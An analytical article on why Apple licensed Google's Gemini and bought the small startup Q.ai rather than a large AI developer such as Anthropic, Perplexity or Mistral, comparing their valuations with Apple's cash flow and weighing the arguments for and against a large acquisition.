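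In public, Cook was more open to acquisitions. On a call with analysts on July 31, 2025, he said Apple had bought about seven companies that year, not all of them in AI, and was "very open" to acquisitions that would speed up its plans, according to live notes by MacDailyNews (2025). EMARKETER reported that Apple was open to such deals regardless of the target's size.

Cook's answer did not commit Apple to any deal. The Information's *Apple's Aversion to Big Deals Could Thwart Its AI Push* (2025) reports that bankers had pitched large AI deals to Apple that summer, and that the only reply so far had been "not so much". MacRumors' summary adds that Apple told them it would keep to smaller AI deals. This is consistent with Cook's answer, since a company can be open to a large purchase in principle and still reject every one that bankers propose. Apple's "smaller" deals could still be worth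 more than $1 billion, as the Q.ai purchase later was.

### Why Apple chose Google's Gemini

Apple met its immediate need for a more capable AI model by licensing Google's. On January 12, 2026, about two and a half weeks before Apple confirmed the Q.ai purchase, the two companies announced a multi-year collaboration. Apple would base its next generation of models on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and use them in a more capable Siri.

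Neither company published the price. The usual figure is about $1 billion a year, which 9to5Mac repeated in its report on Gurman's comments on TBPN, a technology talk show. Gurman said Apple had first pursued a deal with Anthropic, but Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year and fees that could double over time. Neither Apple nor Anthropic is known to have confirmed this. If Gurman is right, Apple found Anthropic too expensive even as a supplier.

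Gurman also said that Apple at first preferred Anthropic and OpenAI because the future of its search deal with Google was uncertain. Google pays Apple roughly $20 billion a year to be the default search engine in Safari, and the antitrust case threatened those payments. In September 2025, a federal judge allowed Google to keep paying for default placement, but not for exclusivity.

That ruling made Google a safer partner and weakened the case for buying Perplexity. Gurman had written in June that Apple probably wouldn't enter talks with Perplexity until the court decided, because Apple might need a replacement for Google. Two days after the ruling, Smith (2025), in *Frustrated Wall Street analysts want Apple to buy Perplexity*, reported that Apple was instead planning to improve Siri to compete with Perplexity.

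Apple also used Anthropic's models while it licensed Google's. Gurman said that Apple ran custom versions of Claude on its own servers for product development and internal tools. Apple could use one company's models in Siri and another's for its engineers, and could change either supplier when the contract allowed. Using a competitor's models would be harder to justify if Apple had just spent $100 billion on one of these companies.

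Apple did give up some control. MacRumors' *Apple Reportedly Looking to Acquire AI Chip Companies* (2026) reported that Apple's engineers tried to run Gemini on the company's own servers but found that the chips, designed with Macs in mind, could not handle such a large model. Apple therefore had to send part of the new Siri's work to Nvidia chips in Google's data centers, although a year earlier it had wanted any outside model to run on its own hardware.

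The arrangement did produce something Apple could sell. In April 2026, Cook was still promising a more personalized Siri later that year. By November, John Ternus, Cook's successor as chief executive, was presenting "the all-new Siri AI" in Apple's annual results as part of the holiday lineup.

### What Apple could afford

Apple could easily have afforded Perplexity or Mistral, and in early 2025 it could have afforded Anthropic. It had $147 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Apple Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. It also had $85 billion of debt, which left $62 billion of net cash.

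Apple's income matters more than its savings. Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after it pays for buildings and equipment. Apple's was $136.1 billion in fiscal 2026, up 38% from the year before, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026). That is about $374 million a day.

Anthropic's price rose much faster. A funding round valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025, still its latest valuation when the rumors peaked that summer. Later rounds valued it at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026, two weeks after Apple confirmed the Q.ai purchase. The table shows how long Apple would take to generate each amount at its fiscal 2026 rate.

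| Item | Amount | Time for Apple to generate it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini licence for one year, as reported | about $1 billion | under 3 days |
| Q.ai | $1.5 billion to $2 billion | 4 to 5 days |
| Perplexity's valuation, June 2025 | $14 billion | 5 weeks |
| Mistral, Siegler's estimate of the price | at least $15 billion | 6 weeks |
| Perplexity, Siegler's estimate of the price | about $30 billion | 11 weeks |
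| Anthropic's valuation, March 2025 | $61.5 billion | 5 months |
| Anthropic, Siegler's estimate of the price | at least $100 billion | 9 months |
| Anthropic's valuation, September 2025 | $183 billion | 16 months |
| Anthropic's valuation, February 2026 | $380 billion | 2 years and 9 months |

The valuations are what investors agreed a company was worth when they bought a small part of it. A buyer normally has to pay more for the whole company, which is why Siegler's estimates are so much higher. Anthropic's latest valuation in the table is also ten months old.

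By February 2026, Anthropic's valuation of $380 billion was more than two and a half times Apple's cash and securities. Apple could have paid in shares, since its market value reached about $5.04 trillion by December, and $380 billion would be about 7.5% of that. But Apple spends much of its cash buying back shares, and issuing so many new ones would undo several years of buybacks.

If Apple had bought Anthropic, it would also have had to pay for the enormous computing power that the largest models need, either by buying the computers itself or by continuing to rent them, largely from competitors. Apple has avoided building computing power on that scale. It spent $9 billion on capital investment in fiscal 2026, down from $12.7 billion the year before, while Alphabet spent more than five times Apple's annual total in a single quarter.

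Either Perplexity or Mistral would have cost Apple only weeks of cash flow, so price cannot be the whole reason Apple bought neither.

### The case for buying a large developer

Supporters of a large purchase mostly argued that Apple was short of AI specialists. Gurman wrote that Perplexity would bring talent, a known brand and a consumer product, and could help Apple recruit others. *Apple's AI efforts 'have struck midnight'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, considered buying Perplexity the only way for Apple to avoid falling further behind.

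Events since then have not supported Ives. Apple released a new Siri and had the best fiscal year in its history without buying Perplexity. But the licence with Google may have worked only because Google chose to offer it. Apple's sales also don't show how good its AI is, since people were buying record numbers of iPhones before the new Siri existed.

Siegler's argument about control has held up better. He thought Apple should be "some level of player" in AI, even if it did not win, so that it would not depend entirely on other companies, especially ones aligned with its competitors. Google makes Android, the main alternative to the iPhone's software, and now supplies the model behind Siri. It could raise the price when the contract ends, or keep its best models for its own phones. Apple would be in a weak position if no other developer had a model as good, but in 2026 several did.

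Buying Anthropic for $100 billion in March 2025 would look cheap in hindsight, because investors valued the company at $380 billion eleven months later. But Anthropic might not have grown as fast under Apple. It sells its models to many other businesses, including some of Apple's competitors, and they might have been reluctant to buy from Apple. Apple might also have wanted Anthropic's researchers to work on Siri.

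### The case against

Price was the most common objection, but the columnist Dave Lee also questioned whether the likely targets had what Apple needed. In *Apple Has No Need to Panic-Buy Its Way to AI Glory* (2025), written for Bloomberg Opinion, Lee pointed out that Perplexity built its product on models from OpenAI, Google and others. Apple lacked a good model of its own that could run on its devices. Buying Perplexity would have given Apple more people to work on such a model, but not the model itself.

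This objection does not apply to Anthropic or Mistral, which develop their own models. Mistral specializes in relatively small, fast models, which is what a phone needs. The larger obstacle to buying Mistral was political. Siegler doubted that the European Union would ever approve a sale to Apple after years of conflict with the company, and Chikirou's question to the French government shows that some politicians were ready to oppose one.

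Anthropic's owners and structure would also have been obstacles. Siegler put the combined stake of Amazon and Google at just under 40% in June 2025. Both had reasons to refuse a sale, because Anthropic was a large customer of their data centers and Apple competes with them. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic chooses some of the company's directors, so a high price alone might not have persuaded the board. Regulators would almost certainly have spent a long time examining a purchase of that size.

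Lee also warned that a large purchase could cause "bitter culture clashes" and months of distraction. He thought Apple would do better to offer very high salaries to individuals. In The Information's *Why Tim Cook Is Right to Avoid Big Acquisitions*, Martin Peers described big acquisitions that went badly. AT&T bought Time Warner in 2018 for $102 billion, including debt. When it spun off the business four years later, it got back about $40 billion, and its investors received shares that soon lost value. Microsoft quickly reversed its 2014 purchase of Nokia's phone business. Peers concluded that buying young companies cheaply works better.

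Two famous failures don't prove that large acquisitions usually fail, and neither company was an AI developer. But Peers's argument fits Apple, which had never made a purchase larger than Beats. It had no experience absorbing a company worth tens of billions of dollars, let alone one whose researchers could find other work within days.

Buying a company does not keep its people forever. Daniel Gross sold Apple the personal assistant app Cue in 2013 and later left to co-found the AI company Safe Superintelligence. According to Gurman, Apple and Meta were both trying to hire him in June 2025. Aviad Maizels, who left Apple after it bought PrimeSense, is an even closer example.

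Federighi's argument that Apple could do the work itself is harder to judge. Apple raised its research and development spending by 32% in fiscal 2026, to $45.8 billion. The increase of about $11 billion was at least five times the price of Q.ai, though it covers chips and new devices as well as AI models. But Federighi was one of the two executives in charge of the new Siri, and Apple still had to get its most important model from Google. He was right that Apple did not need to buy an AI developer, but so far Apple has still had to rely on one.

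### Why Q.ai was easier to buy

Q.ai avoided most of these problems. It was small and had no customers to support. Google was the only large Apple competitor linked to its known main shareholders, and Google's venture arm was willing to sell. Apple already knew Maizels and could take in the whole team without running a separate business.

Apple also had more reason to own Q.ai's technology than a language model. It can replace one language model with another if the price rises or a competitor's model improves, although the work takes time. A silent speech sensor would have to fit inside an earphone or a pair of glasses, and Apple would have to design the chips, software and battery around it years in advance. Relying on an outside supplier for the sensor would be risky, especially if the supplier were a startup that Meta or Google could buy. Apple has not given this explanation, but it is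 consistent with what the company did in both cases.

Apple also risked far less on Q.ai. A failed $100 billion purchase would have cost it most of a year's cash flow and probably distracted its executives for years.

### Apple's policy and deals since January 2026

Apple changed its financial policy three months after the Q.ai purchase, and some people took this as a sign that it was preparing for larger deals. Since 2018 it had aimed to become "net cash neutral", which means holding about as much cash as debt. It had reduced its net cash by more than $100 billion since then, mostly by returning money to shareholders. On April 30, 2026, chief financial officer Kevan Parekh told analysts that net cash neutrality was no longer a formal target and that Apple would evaluate its cash and its debt independently.

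Morgan Stanley analyst Erik Woodring asked whether Apple would invest in its own projects or in acquisitions ("organic versus inorganic"). Parekh did not answer that part of the question. He said the change would let Apple make better economic decisions about how to use its cash and debt, and then talked about returning money to shareholders. The board had just authorized another $100 billion of share repurchases.

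This is weak evidence that Apple plans a large acquisition. The new policy lets Apple keep more cash, which would help with an acquisition, but also with data centers, higher memory prices or a recession. On the same call, Ternus promised to continue Cook's "deliberateness, and discipline" in financial decisions. In October, a month after Ternus took over, Apple moved its acquisitions team back under the chief financial officer, which does not suggest that he wanted the team to take more risks.

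Apple's known purchases since January have been small. In May it made a deal for the staff and technology of Animato, a startup that worked on virtual avatars. In October the European Commission's list of acquisitions by large platforms showed that Apple had acqui-hired Huxe. Mendes described Huxe's product as an audio app that produced daily briefings from a user's email and calendar, and podcast-style conversations on chosen subjects. Three former developers of Google's NotebookLM, a similar research tool, had announced the app in mid-2025. At the end of October, MacRumors reported that Apple had acquired Ascend.io, which makes software that automates data handling. None of these deals has a known price, and none involved a developer of large AI models.

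Most 2026 reports of possible larger purchases concern chips. On July 15, The Information reported that Apple was looking to buy companies that could help it develop AI chips for servers. Reuters' *Apple chasing AI chip company deals, The Information reports* and MacRumors repeated the story, but neither added a separate source. MacRumors also mentioned reports that Apple wanted to buy companies that could shrink AI models to run better on iPhones.

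Both ideas fit the weaknesses that the Gemini arrangement exposed. Apple's own AI server chip, known internally as Baltra, was due in 2026 but running late. A more powerful server chip, based on the planned M7 Ultra, was unlikely to be ready before 2029. Buying Anthropic would not have solved this problem, because Anthropic also depends on other companies' chips and data centers. Apple has had more success buying chip designers, starting with P.A. Semi. But that purchase helped it make efficient processors for phones, and a company that could help it replace Nvidia's server chips would probably cost far more.
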